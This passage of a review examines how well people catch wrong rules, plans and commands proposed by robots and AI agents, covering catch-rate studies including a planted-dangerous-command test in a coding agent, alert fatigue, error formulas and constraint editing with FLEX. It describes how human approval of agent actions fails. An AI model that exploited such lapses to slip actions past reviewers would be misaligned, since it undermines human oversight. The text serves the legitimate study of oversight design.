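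In one task, people needed a text pattern that accepts only valid calendar dates, but all four candidates were faulty. Of 50 people who chose from a plain list, 26% correctly concluded that none was correct. In two groups of 50 who judged examples, 70% and 66% eliminated every candidate. A parent would face a similar situation if a robot offered four wrong interpretations of a rule.

Examples helped more in some cases than in others. On three sets of access rules, which covered financial and legal documents, student assignments, and servers and firewalls, people chose correctly 40% to 46% of the time from a list and 60% to 70% of the time with examples. The document rules were the only set for which the improvement was statistically significant in both groups that judged examples. Examples made little difference on another text pattern, for variable names (58% against 50%).

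With LTL, novices who judged examples ended up with the right formula 56% of the time, compared with 43% and 44% for trained people in two earlier studies. The novices had an easier task, though, because the trained people had to write their formulas from scratch.

Examples also led people to reject more candidates. On the access rules, people who judged examples were two to four times as likely to reject every candidate, even though one was always correct. For a safety rule this is probably worth it, since a parent who wrongly rejects a rule only has to repeat it.

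Roy and Huang tested their example questions only on a simulated teacher. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) relies on non-experts to validate and correct STL rules without reading the formulas. PICK's results give a better idea of how reliably real people make such checks.

### Approving a plan

A plan is easier to picture than a rule because it describes one sequence of actions. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people plans for a robot that uses two grippers to carry balls between rooms. Each person judged two plans from each of four planners and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones.

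People accepted 88% of the plans from a conventional search algorithm, all of which were correct. Only half of a language model's plans were correct, and people judged an average of 1.52 out of two correctly, or 76%. If they accepted the model's correct plans as often as the algorithm's, they must have caught about 64% of its wrong ones. This is a rough estimate, since the two kinds of plan may not have been equally easy to check.

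Accuracy rose to 88% when the language model's plans came with an explanation, but in these explanations people were also told whether the plan was right. For example, they read that a plan was wrong because the robot never moved one of the balls, before deciding whether to accept it. They still made the wrong decision 12% of the time. A household robot couldn't offer the same help when asking people to check its rules, because if it knew which rules were wrong, it wouldn't need to ask.

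In the fourth condition, people picked a step from which the language model should rewrite the plan, then judged the new version. Accuracy was 69%, and trust in the planner rose slightly, although the same model had written both versions. Neither the change in accuracy nor the rise in trust was statistically significant. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision fixed the problem. A parent who has just corrected the robot might check its second attempt less carefully for the same reason.

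The results were much worse in a larger study of everyday tasks. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an assistant built on GPT-3.5 that wrote step-by-step plans for six tasks in a simulation, such as setting an alarm, booking a flight and paying a credit card bill. Three plans were correct and three had flaws. For each plan, people said whether they trusted it to produce the right result.

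Across all conditions, only 3% to 27% of people distrusted any given flawed plan. Some participants could edit the plans first, which makes it harder to compare their distrust of flawed and correct plans. The 127 who couldn't were, on average, as likely to distrust a correct plan as a flawed one (13% for both).

Some of these flaws were minor. The credit card payment plan was imperfect, but the assistant still got the right result in 78% of unattended runs, so people who trusted the plan were often right about the outcome. The currency exchange plan had a more serious flaw. It put two transactions into one step and the assistant carried out only one of them, so the task failed every time unless someone changed the plan. A tutorial had warned people about this kind of error, but in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, only 11% and 20% distrusted it.

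Letting people edit the plans didn't solve the problem. Their edits made the currency plan slightly better on average but all three correct plans worse. For the alarm, success fell from 95% to 75% when people could edit the plan and the assistant then ran unattended.

### Letting a robot hand over a knife

Zhang and Soh (2023), in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, measured whether people stop a robot from doing something it does badly. Their 65 participants imagined washing dishes with help from a robot arm, which they watched on video for safety. They could let the robot pass them each of four items (a spatula, an egg whisk, a pair of scissors and a knife) or fetch the item themselves. They did not know that the robot would always drop the knife.

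In one group, the robot passed the first three items without trouble, and 21 of 33 people then let it pass the knife. In the other group, the robot was programmed to fumble the scissors if a person had trusted it with the first two items, and only nine of 32 people let it pass the knife. So 36% of the first group caught the bad action, compared with 72% of the second.

The effect is larger among people who had let the robot pass everything until then. After it handed over the scissors successfully, one of 15 stepped in before it passed the knife. After the deliberate failure, 18 of 20 did. Five others in the second group never saw the failure, because they fetched the whisk themselves and the robot then treated them as cautious and went straight to the knife. All five let it pass the knife, explaining that the knife's handle was more like the spatula's, and the robot had passed the spatula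 well.

The participants judged an action rather than a rule and risked only points. Still, the experiment suggests that how often people catch a wrong constraint depends on the robot's record as well as on what the screen shows. A parent may check the 21st rule less carefully if the robot understood the first 20. People may also generalise from the wrong feature, as the participants who compared handles did. A parent who has seen the robot follow a rule about the rug may trust it to follow one about the gate, even though the detector finds rugs more easily than gates.

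### Dangerous commands among harmless ones

The largest measurement comes from software. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs code on a user's computer. In its manual mode, it asks the user to approve individual commands. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the vendor was measuring.

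Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would never actually run. Of the 1,053 testers, 143 rejected it, a catch rate of 13.6%, with a statistical uncertainty of about two percentage points either way. The rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, and those who reached 50 requests may have been clicking through faster from the start.

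In ordinary use, people rejected 3% of single requests but 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented. This fits the idea that people pay more attention to a plan than to one of many small requests. But a rejection doesn't always mean that someone caught an error, because a developer can turn down a safe plan just to try another approach. He et al. also found that people readily trusted flawed plans.

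Anthropic commissioned the test and had an interest in the result. It published the study to announce that an automatic check would replace manual approval as the default on several of its plans, and a low score for human reviewers supports that change. The automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic reports that business-plan users who adopted it completed about 25% more code changes. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

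None of this makes the 13.6% figure wrong. The method places a single bad request among many harmless ones, which is an important strength because it is much closer to real life than a test in which half the items are bad. Independent researchers should repeat it before anyone treats the figure as typical.

### What carries over to a home

The parent has several advantages over the testers. A coding agent can ask for dozens or hundreds of decisions a day, while a parent may confirm only a few rules a month, so the drop after 50 requests shouldn't apply unless the robot asks about every constraint it infers. The parent also knows which gate is which and has a child behind the gate, while the testers worked in an environment that a vendor had set up and had nothing of their own at stake.

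People can also notice a robot's mistakes after approving a rule. A dangerous command can do damage in a second, but a robot that has the wrong gate has to drive down the hallway first, so a parent who approved the wrong rule can still see it coming and stop it. This works only if someone is there to watch. It helps little when a rule lapses too early, because the first sign of the error may be the robot outside the bedroom during a nap, while the parent is in the garden.

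Other differences make the parent's task harder. The parent may be carrying a toddler, while the testers were paid to work at a screen. The planted command was also clearly dangerous, whereas a one-metre circle around the wrong gate doesn't look dangerous.

Measured catch rates range from 13% to about 76%. The highest rate came from the best approval display in Hossain and colleagues' test with 80 volunteers. No one knows where a parent with a robot vacuum falls in that range. Until a designer has measured it, it is reasonable to assume that people catch half of the errors plainly visible on the screen and very few missing rules. This assumption is a judgement, and a designer with a hazardous robot should assume lower rates.

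### How many accepted rules are still wrong

To judge how far to trust a rule that someone has accepted, a designer needs to know how often the robot's interpretation is wrong before anyone checks it, how often people catch a wrong interpretation, and how often they reject a correct one.

Let $p$ be the share of proposed rules that are wrong, $c$ the catch rate and $f$ the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct rules that people reject. Take 1,000 proposed rules with $p$ = 10%, so 100 are wrong and 900 are right. At a catch rate of 13.6%, people accept about 86 of the wrong ones. If they reject 3% of the right ones, they accept 873 of those. The accepted rules then include 86 wrong ones out of 959, or 9.0%. In general, the share of accepted rules that are wrong is

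$$r = \frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

If people instead catch 80% of the wrong rules, they accept only 20 of the 100 and $r$ falls to 2.2%. If the robot tries again after each rejection and is equally likely to be wrong each time, the formula still holds for the rules that people finally accept.

The effect of the review is easier to see when the formula is rearranged into odds:

$$\frac{r}{1-r} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-c}{1-f}$$

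The last fraction is the whole effect of the person's review. If $c$ equals $f$, the fraction is 1 and the review changes nothing, however many rules people reject. This happened with He and colleagues' plans. The table applies several measured pairs of rates to robots that misinterpret 2%, 10% or 40% of rules. The 40% rate is roughly the share of constraints proposed by Brunke and colleagues' robot arm that were surplus.

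| Reviewers who perform like | $c$ | $f$ | Still wrong if $p$ = 2% | If $p$ = 10% | If $p$ = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People judging everyday plans (He and colleagues) | 13% | 13% | 2.0% | 10% | 40% |
| Testers approving commands (Anthropic) | 13.6% | 3% | 1.8% | 9.0% | 37% |
| Volunteers with a short description (Hossain and colleagues) | 45% | 8% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 29% |
| Volunteers with the consequence spelled out (Hossain and colleagues) | 76% | 14% | 0.6% | 3.0% | 16% |
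| A hypothetical careful parent | 80% | 3% | 0.4% | 2.2% | 12% |

The 3% in the second row is the overall rejection rate in ordinary use, which should be close to the false rejection rate if nearly all ordinary requests are harmless.

When reviewers catch few wrong rules, better software helps more than the review does. If reviewers catch 13.6% of wrong rules, cutting the robot's error rate from 10% to 5% lowers the share of accepted rules that are wrong from 9.0% to 4.5%. With the robot's error rate still at 10%, reviewers would have to catch 59% of wrong rules to get the same result.

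If 9.0% of accepted rules are wrong and the errors are independent, a home with 20 rules has an 85% chance of having at least one wrong rule. At 2.2%, the chance is still 36%. If a robot misinterprets 10% of rules, people would have to catch 91% of those errors to reduce the share of accepted rules that are wrong to 1%. People did not reach that catch rate in any of these studies.

A single catch rate can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose that 10% of a robot's confirmation screens contain an error: 4% show the wrong object, 3% show the wrong distance, and 3% leave out a rule. People catch 80% of the wrong objects, 50% of the wrong distances, and 10% of the missing rules. The overall catch rate is 50%, but missing rules make up 54% of the errors that people miss.

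### Measuring the catch rate of a design

A researcher can measure how often people catch wrong constraints by planting errors. Participants state rules to the robot, the software alters some of its interpretations before showing them, and the researcher counts how many of the altered ones people reject. The share of unaltered interpretations that people reject is the false rejection rate. If the robot also makes errors of its own, the researcher has to find them and score them separately.

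The planted errors should cover all the ways in which a rule can go wrong. For a parent who has asked the robot to stay a metre from the bedroom gate until three o'clock, they could look like this:

| Error | What the robot shows | What counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | "Drive slowly" near the bedroom gate | The parent rejects it or changes it to "keep out" |
| Wrong object | A region around the stair gate | The parent rejects it or moves the region |
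| Wrong distance | A buffer of 20 centimetres | The parent rejects it or enlarges the buffer |
| Wrong duration | A rule that ends with this cleaning run | The parent rejects it or corrects the end time |
| Missing rule | Only the gate, though the parent also mentioned the stairs | The parent adds the stairs |

The last row needs a button for adding a rule. If the only options are "accept" and "reject", a parent who notices the omission has no clear way to report it. A separate test should cover hazards that the participant never mentioned. The researcher lists the serious hazards in the room beforehand, then counts how many people add on their own after seeing the robot's list.

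The errors should also be realistic, and the best source is the mistakes the robot makes in its own tests. For systems that show formulas or translations of them, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* (Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, 2024) catalogues common misreadings that can serve as errors to plant.

Several choices in a study's design can inflate the share of wrong constraints that people catch. If half the screens are wrong, as in most of the laboratory studies above, people may learn to look for errors. An error rate of one in ten or lower is closer to that of a real home. Participants who know the study is about catching mistakes will probably look harder than they would in their own kitchen, so it is better to give them another task and explain the purpose afterwards. They should agree beforehand that the study will withhold some details. At least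 some sessions should come after weeks of use, since the knife experiment suggests that a good record makes people less watchful.

The researcher should also ask people why they rejected a rule, because someone who rejects the region around the stair gate because of its colour hasn't caught the error. A planted error should never control a real robot. Anthropic's testers saw altered text, but approving it didn't run anything dangerous. In a home, the software should keep enforcing the correct rule whatever the parent presses, and reveal the planted error when the session ends.

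The number of trials limits what such a test can show. For $n$ independent trials, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\, 1.96\sqrt{\frac{c(1-c)}{n}}$$

With 50 trials and a catch rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, so the true rate could be from 36% to 64%. If a robot misinterprets 10% of rules, between 4.0% and 6.8% of the accepted rules would then be wrong. The margin shrinks to seven points with 200 trials and three with 1,000. The formula for this margin is inaccurate when the catch rate is near 0% or 100%. If none of 50 people notices a missing rule, the true catch rate could still be as high as about 6%.

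Each kind of error needs 50 trials, so a test of all five kinds needs 250. Repeated trials with the same few people count for less, because a careless person tends to be careless every time. If ten people do five trials each and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.3, the 50 trials are worth only about 23 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to 21 points. A study comparing two displays needs about 90 independent trials with each to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement in the catch rate from 50% to 70%.

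## What confirmation costs the user

Displays that help people catch more errors also take more work to use. In the test by Hossain and colleagues, the display with the highest catch rate averaged 43 on a standard workload questionnaire, compared with 27 for the shortest prompt. People using that display took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that rate, a parent would need 55 minutes to review 100 rules.

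A robot's question takes time to read, and it can also interrupt something else the parent is doing, which then takes time to resume. If the question comes late, the parent has to recall the situation it refers to. If the robot never asks, the parent has to keep track of what information the robot still lacks. Researchers have measured these burdens separately, and reducing one can increase another.

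### The time an answer takes

In *ProCompNav*, Kwon, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied questions from a robot that has to find one particular piece of furniture among several similar ones. Their 20 participants answered on a web page, with a picture of the target in view. The median answer took 2.69 seconds with buttons for "yes", "no" and "don't know", and 9.25 seconds when people had to type. All 20 preferred the buttons.

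The two sets of questions came from different search methods. Each person answered 13 yes-or-no questions and 27 open ones. At the median pace, the yes-or-no questions would take about 35 seconds and the open ones just over four minutes. Typing accounts for part of the difference in time per question, so speech would probably narrow it.

A quick answer can do more damage if it is wrong, because the robot discards a whole group of candidates after each yes or no and can't bring any back. In simulation, the robot reached the target in 23.7% of searches, falling to 17.1% when a fifth of the answers were reversed but only to 21.2% when a fifth were "I don't know". A parent in a hurry should therefore have a "not sure" button, and pressing it should leave the stricter reading of the rule in force.

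### During the task or afterwards

*EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of teaching a household robot about personal belongings. Smart glasses show the robot what the wearer sees, and the robot asks about things it can't guess, such as who owns a mug or where it belongs. Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied away five objects in each of three rounds, in a laboratory furnished as a home.

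In one round, people decided for themselves what to tell the robot. In two others, the robot asked them questions, either after they had finished tidying or while they were handling the objects. In both of these, it looked for the same information and asked at most three questions per object. The order of the rounds varied between people. Burdens are average ratings from 1 to 7, where higher is worse.

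| Measure | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Keeping track of what the robot doesn't know | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Having to recall the context | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| People who ranked it first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

Hu and colleagues predicted that questions from the robot would make it easier to keep track of its gaps. The results supported this both for questions asked after the task (p = 0.002) and for questions asked during it (p = 0.007).

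They also predicted that people would find it easier to recall the context when the robot asked during the task. The evidence for this is preliminary. Ratings on one questionnaire item supported the prediction (p = 0.004), but two related items showed no significant difference between asking during the task and asking afterwards. When the questions came afterwards, people had also moved away from the table and answered everything in one go, so the delay alone may not explain the result.

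The remaining prediction was that questions during the task would interrupt people more than questions afterwards. The direct comparison supported this (p = 0.046), but the test across all three rounds was not significant (p = 0.096), so the result is tentative. Overall workload didn't differ significantly either, though a study of 18 people could easily miss a modest difference.

In interviews, participants described problems that the ratings didn't capture. One person heard the robot say "Okay, I've remembered it" and had no idea what it had remembered. Another couldn't tell whether the robot hadn't asked about some things because they were unimportant or because it had overlooked them. The robot's questions were about belongings rather than hazards, and the study didn't measure whether the robot ended up with correct information.

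In a second study by Kwon and colleagues, 20 people could do other work while a simulated robot searched a home. In one session, they waited almost three minutes and then got three yes-or-no questions about five seconds apart. In the other, they got a question about once a minute. Fourteen preferred the grouped questions, and 12 answered them faster (the median was 5.28 seconds, against 6.27). If people were equally likely to prefer either format, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in nine.

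In EgoAsk, by contrast, most people liked being asked during the task, but the questions were about the object in their hand. The search questions, which people preferred in a batch, had nothing to do with the participants' other work, and the picture on the screen meant that they had nothing to recall. A robot could therefore ask about the gate while the parent is closing it and save its question about the rug for later.

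The timing of an interruption also affects the user. In a controlled experiment with 50 people, Bailey and Konstan (2006), in *On the need for attention-aware systems*, measured the effects of interrupting people working at a computer. People took longer, made more errors and felt more anxious when interrupted in the middle of a task than at natural breaks, according to *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026).

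In some workplaces, the errors can be serious. *When Hospital Robots Ask Staff for Help* (2026) cites research that links interruptions of nurses to mistakes in giving medication. It adds that in a hospital with many robots, the software that assigns jobs to the robots also determines how many requests staff receive at busy times.

### A button instead of a question

Terashima and colleagues tested a robot that relies on the user to interrupt it. It took orders and served customers in a mock restaurant. Customers could press a single button on a tablet to signal that something had gone wrong, but could not use it to specify what. A language model then used the order and the robot's actions so far to guess the mistake and make a new plan.

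The robot completed 21 of 38 tasks (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. Average anxiety about the robot's behaviour was 3.1 on a five-point scale without the button and 2.2 with it. Different people took part in the two conditions.

The button explains only part of this improvement. People used it to rescue eight tasks, but the robot completed another 35 of the 50 (70%) without help, already more than 55%. The robot may have had easier orders or better luck in the second condition. Terashima and colleagues suggest that just having a button reassured people, since most never pressed it. But a robot that fails less often would also make people less anxious.

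The results also give a rough idea of how many failures people notice. Fifteen of the 50 tasks went wrong, and customers pressed the button in eight of those (53%). The customers were watching the robot closely and knew what they had ordered. A parent spends no time on a button until something goes wrong, but it helps only if someone notices the problem.

### How burden lowers the catch rate

Each additional question can reduce the attention people give to the others, which may be why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

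A similar change may happen over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes written by AI agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. Approval of changes written by humans fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient overall. But the agents' code may have improved, which would justify more approvals.

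Hospitals have long had this problem with drug warnings. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two possible causes of alert fatigue: people have too much to process, or they stop responding to alerts they have seen many times. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites a study in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit, and by another 10% with each 5% increase in repeated alerts. A household robot that asks about the gate before every nap could cause the same problem with only one question a day.

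People can also turn approval prompts off, and a quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start that way. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about coding agents and found automatic approval in 80 of them. Some of the users in those 80 reports had accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session.

When a user switches off a coding agent's confirmation prompts, every action goes ahead. If the parent turns off a robot's questions, the robot can instead keep enforcing the strictest plausible reading of each rule. This leaves some cleaning undone but keeps the protection in place.

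To see how asking less can catch more, suppose that a robot has inferred 100 candidate rules and five are wrong. The catch rates in this example come from Anthropic's coding test, since nobody has measured them for household rules. If the robot asks about all 100 in random order, people catch 17% of the wrong rules in the first half and 5% in the second. On average, each half contains 2.5 wrong rules, so the expected number caught is

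$$2.5 \times 0.17 + 2.5 \times 0.05 = 0.55$$

Now suppose the robot asks only about the 20 rules it doubts most, and these include four of the wrong ones. People then catch $4 \times 0.17 = 0.68$ wrong rules on average, while answering a fifth as many questions. If the robot's doubts are less accurate and the 20 include only three wrong rules, people catch 0.51 on average and the advantage disappears.

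If people were willing to answer all 100 questions, they would catch even more wrong rules if the robot asked about the most doubtful ones first. They would catch at least 0.73 on average, because they would also have a small chance of catching the fifth. The order of the questions therefore accounts for most of the benefit, and the main reasons to stop at 20 are to save time and to keep people from switching the questions off. If a quarter of parents switched them off when they saw 100 in random order, the average number of wrong rules caught would drop from 0.55 to 0.41.

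All of these policies leave more than four of the five wrong rules in place. The saved time would be better spent showing each rule properly. With the best display from Hossain and colleagues' test, 20 decisions would take 11 minutes, and people would catch about three of the four wrong rules. With the shortest prompt, 100 decisions would take 27 minutes, and people would catch 2.25 of the five. These estimates optimistically assume that catch rates from a test with 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, would hold for longer reviews in which few rules are wrong.

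### A model of how often to check

Checking too rarely also wastes time, because an early mistake can spoil everything that follows. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, modeled this trade-off for software agents that carry out long tasks, such as filling a shopping cart. They first watched eight people supervise such agents. People usually checked whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, went through the steps from the start to find the first error. They then told the agent how to correct the error and waited while it redid the rest.

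The model calculates how long this cycle should take for each possible schedule of checks. Suppose that the user has verified everything up to step $i$ and the next check comes after step $j$. If every step has the same chance $p$ of being right, the expected time from there to the end is

$$T(i,j) = t_c + p^{\,j-i}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} p^{\,m-i-1}(1-p)\Big[(m-i)\,t_d + t_f + (j-m+1)\,t_r + V(m-1)\Big]$$

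Here $t_c$ is the time to confirm a result, $t_d$ the time to inspect one step, $t_f$ the time to explain the correction, and $t_r$ the time the agent takes to redo a step. $V(j)$ is the expected time still needed after step $j$ with the best schedule. The sum covers every step $m$ at which the first error could have happened. For example, if the last verified step is 6, the check comes after step 10, and the first error was at step 8, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes three.

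The software starts from the required final check and works backwards to find the fastest schedule. In a simulated task with 16 steps, it placed a check after nearly every step when steps were right 70% of the time or less. When they were right 99% of the time, it kept only the final check. When only a few steps in the middle were unreliable, it concentrated the checks there.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Compared with a single check at the end, the scheduled checks reduced the average time per task from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.5%. They reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Of the participants, 81% preferred the scheduled checks, and 77% disagreed that the checks disrupted their work.

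The saving would probably be smaller in practice, because the comparison seems to use only tasks that contained an error. With the reliability that Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of tasks would have no errors, and the additional checks would only add time to those tasks. They also tested only one schedule of intermediate checks on people.

The model counts only time, and it assumes that a robot can redo a step and that users who check will find the error. Although a robot can vacuum a hallway again, it can't undo waking a child. Even in Zhou and colleagues' first study, people failed to identify an existing error in five of 40 trials. The researchers suggest adding factors other than time to the model and making some checks compulsory when the stakes are high.

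A designer can account for errors that users miss by multiplying the expected loss from not asking by the catch rate, then comparing the result with the cost of asking. Suppose a rule has a 10% chance of being wrong, the loss would be 100, and a question costs 1. With a catch rate of 17%, asking prevents an expected loss of 1.7, so it is worthwhile. If the user tires and the catch rate falls to 5%, asking prevents an expected loss of only 0.5, so it is no longer worthwhile.

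### Ways to ration the questions

Asking only about serious hazards focuses people's attention on the mistakes that would do the most harm. Hospitals have tried grading alerts by severity, but according to the review *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, the evidence so far comes from single-site studies. Severity is also a poor guide to how likely an error is. Some of Zhou and colleagues' participants saw shopping as too trivial to check, although the agents often got it wrong. The robot may also rate the gate rule as minor if it has no record that a child sleeps behind the gate.

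Asking about the most doubtful rules finds more errors per question, as the worked example shows, but it misses the mistakes a robot makes confidently. Adding a few randomly chosen rules to each review would give those mistakes some chance of coming up and help the designer estimate how many there are.

Confirming rules in batches interrupts people less often, but they have to recall more, and each rule has to wait for confirmation. The robot should enforce the cautious reading of a rule until the user confirms it. A long batch also tempts people to look for an "accept all" button, which would turn 20 decisions into one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds a similar problem in coding tools, where approving a whole session at once reduces fatigue by letting the agent do more without review.

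If the robot can recognise natural breaks in the user's activity, those are a good time to ask. Breaks in the robot's own activity are easy for it to detect, but they may not coincide with the user's. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it for another reason. A parent who has just picked up the phone to call a doctor might dismiss a question about the gate in the same way. The robot also has to check that its question is still timely. EgoAsk sometimes took so long to produce a question that the person was already handling the next object.

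In a trial period, the robot asks for confirmation often during its first weeks and less often as it gets things right. Zhou and colleagues' model can do this by updating its estimate of the agent's reliability after each success or failure. But an error nobody notices counts as a success. If 10% of the robot's rules are wrong and the parent catches 17% of those, the parent correctly rejects only 1.7% of all rules. The software would then estimate that it is right about 98% of the time and stop asking. Before it asks less often, it should have the parent carefully check a small sample of rules, using the best display available.

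These methods work better together. A robot could ask immediately about serious hazards it is unsure of, hold other doubtful rules for a short evening review, and include one or two rules chosen at random in each review.

### Reasons to keep asking

Some people want to be asked. One of Hu and colleagues' participants said, "I'd rather be interrupted a few times on the spot than keep worrying afterwards." In the restaurant without a button, customers rated their desire to give more instructions or point out failures at an average of 4.5 out of 5. One of the hospital clinicians explained that a lack of alerts can also tire people, because they then have to search for the information themselves.

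Questions can also bring up things that people wouldn't have thought to say. When the robot in the EgoAsk study asked what a laptop was for, one participant realised that its use and usual place were things "I basically wouldn't say on my own". Similarly, a robot that asks "Is there anywhere upstairs I shouldn't go?" might prompt a parent to add a safety rule about the stairs, which a review of existing rules can't do. Designers who cut questions should probably cut this kind last.

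Every question the robot skips also leaves a rule unchecked. In the worked example, one of the 80 rules the robot doesn't ask about is wrong, and the parent cannot catch it in the review. If that rule lets the robot mop the top step, the time saved was not worth it. The list on the parent's phone should mark these rules as unchecked, so that a parent can review all 100 if they want to.

People who want a robot to ask them questions may not answer them well, and none of these preference studies measured how often people catch a wrong safety rule. But people's preferences differ enough that a single fixed schedule of questions will annoy some households and worry others. A parent should be able to choose how often the robot asks, as long as that setting doesn't change how strictly the robot enforces its rules.

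## Editing and revoking a constraint

A rule that the parent stated clearly and confirmed can still become outdated. The child may start napping at a different time, or the family may move the gate to the kitchen doorway. The parent then has to change a rule that the robot is already enforcing, and the robot has to identify which rule the parent means and what change they want.

### Six kinds of edit

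| Edit | What the parent might say | Effect on the failure set |
|---|---|---|
| Add a rule | "Keep away from the stairs too" | Grows |
| Widen a rule | "All the gates, not only this one" | Grows |
| Narrow a rule | "I only meant the bedroom gate" | Shrinks |
| Change a distance | "Half a metre is enough" | Shrinks or grows |
| Suspend a rule | "You can go past the gate until three" | Shrinks, then grows back |
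| Delete a rule | "Forget about the gate" | Shrinks |

*Revocation* means withdrawing a constraint so that the robot no longer enforces it, either permanently (deletion) or temporarily (suspension).

A robot should handle an ambiguous edit differently depending on whether it tightens or loosens the rules. If a parent with two gates adds a rule about "the gate", the robot can apply it to both until it's clear which one the parent means. If the same parent says "forget about the gate", the robot should keep both rules until it's clear which one to delete. If it guesses and deletes the rule for the stair gate by mistake, the parent may not find out until the robot reaches the stairs.

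People also rarely say which edit they want. A parent who says "You can clean in there now" could mean to suspend the rule for this afternoon or to delete it. Suspension is the better default, because if the parent meant to delete the rule, they only have to repeat the instruction tomorrow. If the robot wrongly deletes the rule, it may vacuum outside the door during tomorrow's nap.

A suspension needs an end time, but the form used by Feng and colleagues has no field for one. The robot also has to plan for that end time. If the rule resumes at three while the robot is in the bedroom, the robot has to drive past the gate to leave, so it should finish early enough to be out by then.

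A correction can also arrive in the middle of a movement. In *RoboThink* (2026), a robot received a corrected instruction after it had started on the wrong task, and its learned controller then completed the right task in only 7% of runs. When the robot retraced its movements before starting again, two different controllers succeeded in 91% and 100% of runs, because retracing returned the robot to positions from which they could do the task. After a safety correction, however, the way back may cross the floor that the parent has just put off limits, so the filter should also check the return path against the new rule.

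### How FLEX turns one correction into several edits

A single sentence can call for more than one edit. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system in which a language model, GPT-4o, edits the list of things that a robot takes into account when it plans a movement. FLEX gives each possible movement $\tau$ a score:

$$R_\theta(\tau) = \theta^\top \Phi(\tau)$$

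Here $\Phi$ is a list of *features*, which are measurable properties such as the distance between the robot's hand and a laptop, and $\theta$ is a list of weights that set how much each feature counts. The robot carries out the movement with the highest score.

A demonstration shows a route but not the reason for it. If a person guides the arm around the left side of a table, they might be avoiding the laptop or the bowl next to it. FLEX therefore chooses the features from spoken or written corrections and sets the weights from demonstrations, instead of learning both from demonstrations.

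Suppose the arm is carrying coffee, and its only feature besides the goal is its distance from a bowl. The user says, "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" FLEX then applies three operations:

1. ADD asks the language model whether the existing features already account for the correction. They don't, so the model proposes the distance to the laptop as a new feature and writes the code to measure it.
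2. GENERALIZE has the model describe the purpose of the correction, which here is to keep liquid away from electronics. The model then checks whether any feature should cover more objects that fit this purpose. The description of the scene lists "electronic" as a property of both the laptop and a phone, so the model replaces the distance to the laptop with the distance to electronic objects.
3. MASK asks about each feature in turn whether the robot still needs it, and removes the bowl.

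The order matters because each operation works on the results of the one before. ADD comes first so that the other two can process the new feature, and MASK comes last so that it evaluates the features in their final form. In any other order, the system would have to repeat some steps.

FLEX has no operation for narrowing a rule. If the user later says "I only meant the laptop", FLEX would have to add a laptop feature and remove the one for electronics. GENERALIZE runs between those two steps and could widen the new feature again.

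### How well FLEX worked

The first test used a simulated robot on a nine-by-nine grid. In one version, the robot had to avoid a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge. Seven scenarios each required a different combination of the three operations. The score ran from 0 for the worst possible route to 1 for the best.

| How the system edited its features | Lowest average score in any scenario | Highest |
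|---|---|---|
| Only added features | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Listed every feature, then removed some | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Rewrote the whole list in one step | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| FLEX | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These scenarios favour FLEX because the researchers built them around its three operations. The results still show that a system with only one kind of edit fails when the user needs another. They also show that a language model that rewrites the whole list is unpredictable. It scored lowest in the scenario that required adding only one feature.

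The researchers also ran each operation 105 times on its own. ADD made the wrong edit in 8.6% of trials, GENERALIZE in 5.7% and MASK in 3.8%. If these errors are independent, about one correction in six would lead to at least one wrong edit.

MASK can wrongly remove a feature the robot needs, even though the user never asked for a deletion. In a household system built this way, a parent's remark about the rug could remove the rule about the gate. It would be safer for MASK to propose deletions and let the parent decide.

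In the second test, a simulated robot arm received five corrections in a row, and the objects on the table changed between them. The arm carried coffee near electronics, a candle near things that burn, or a bowling ball near things that break. The coffee sequence went like this:

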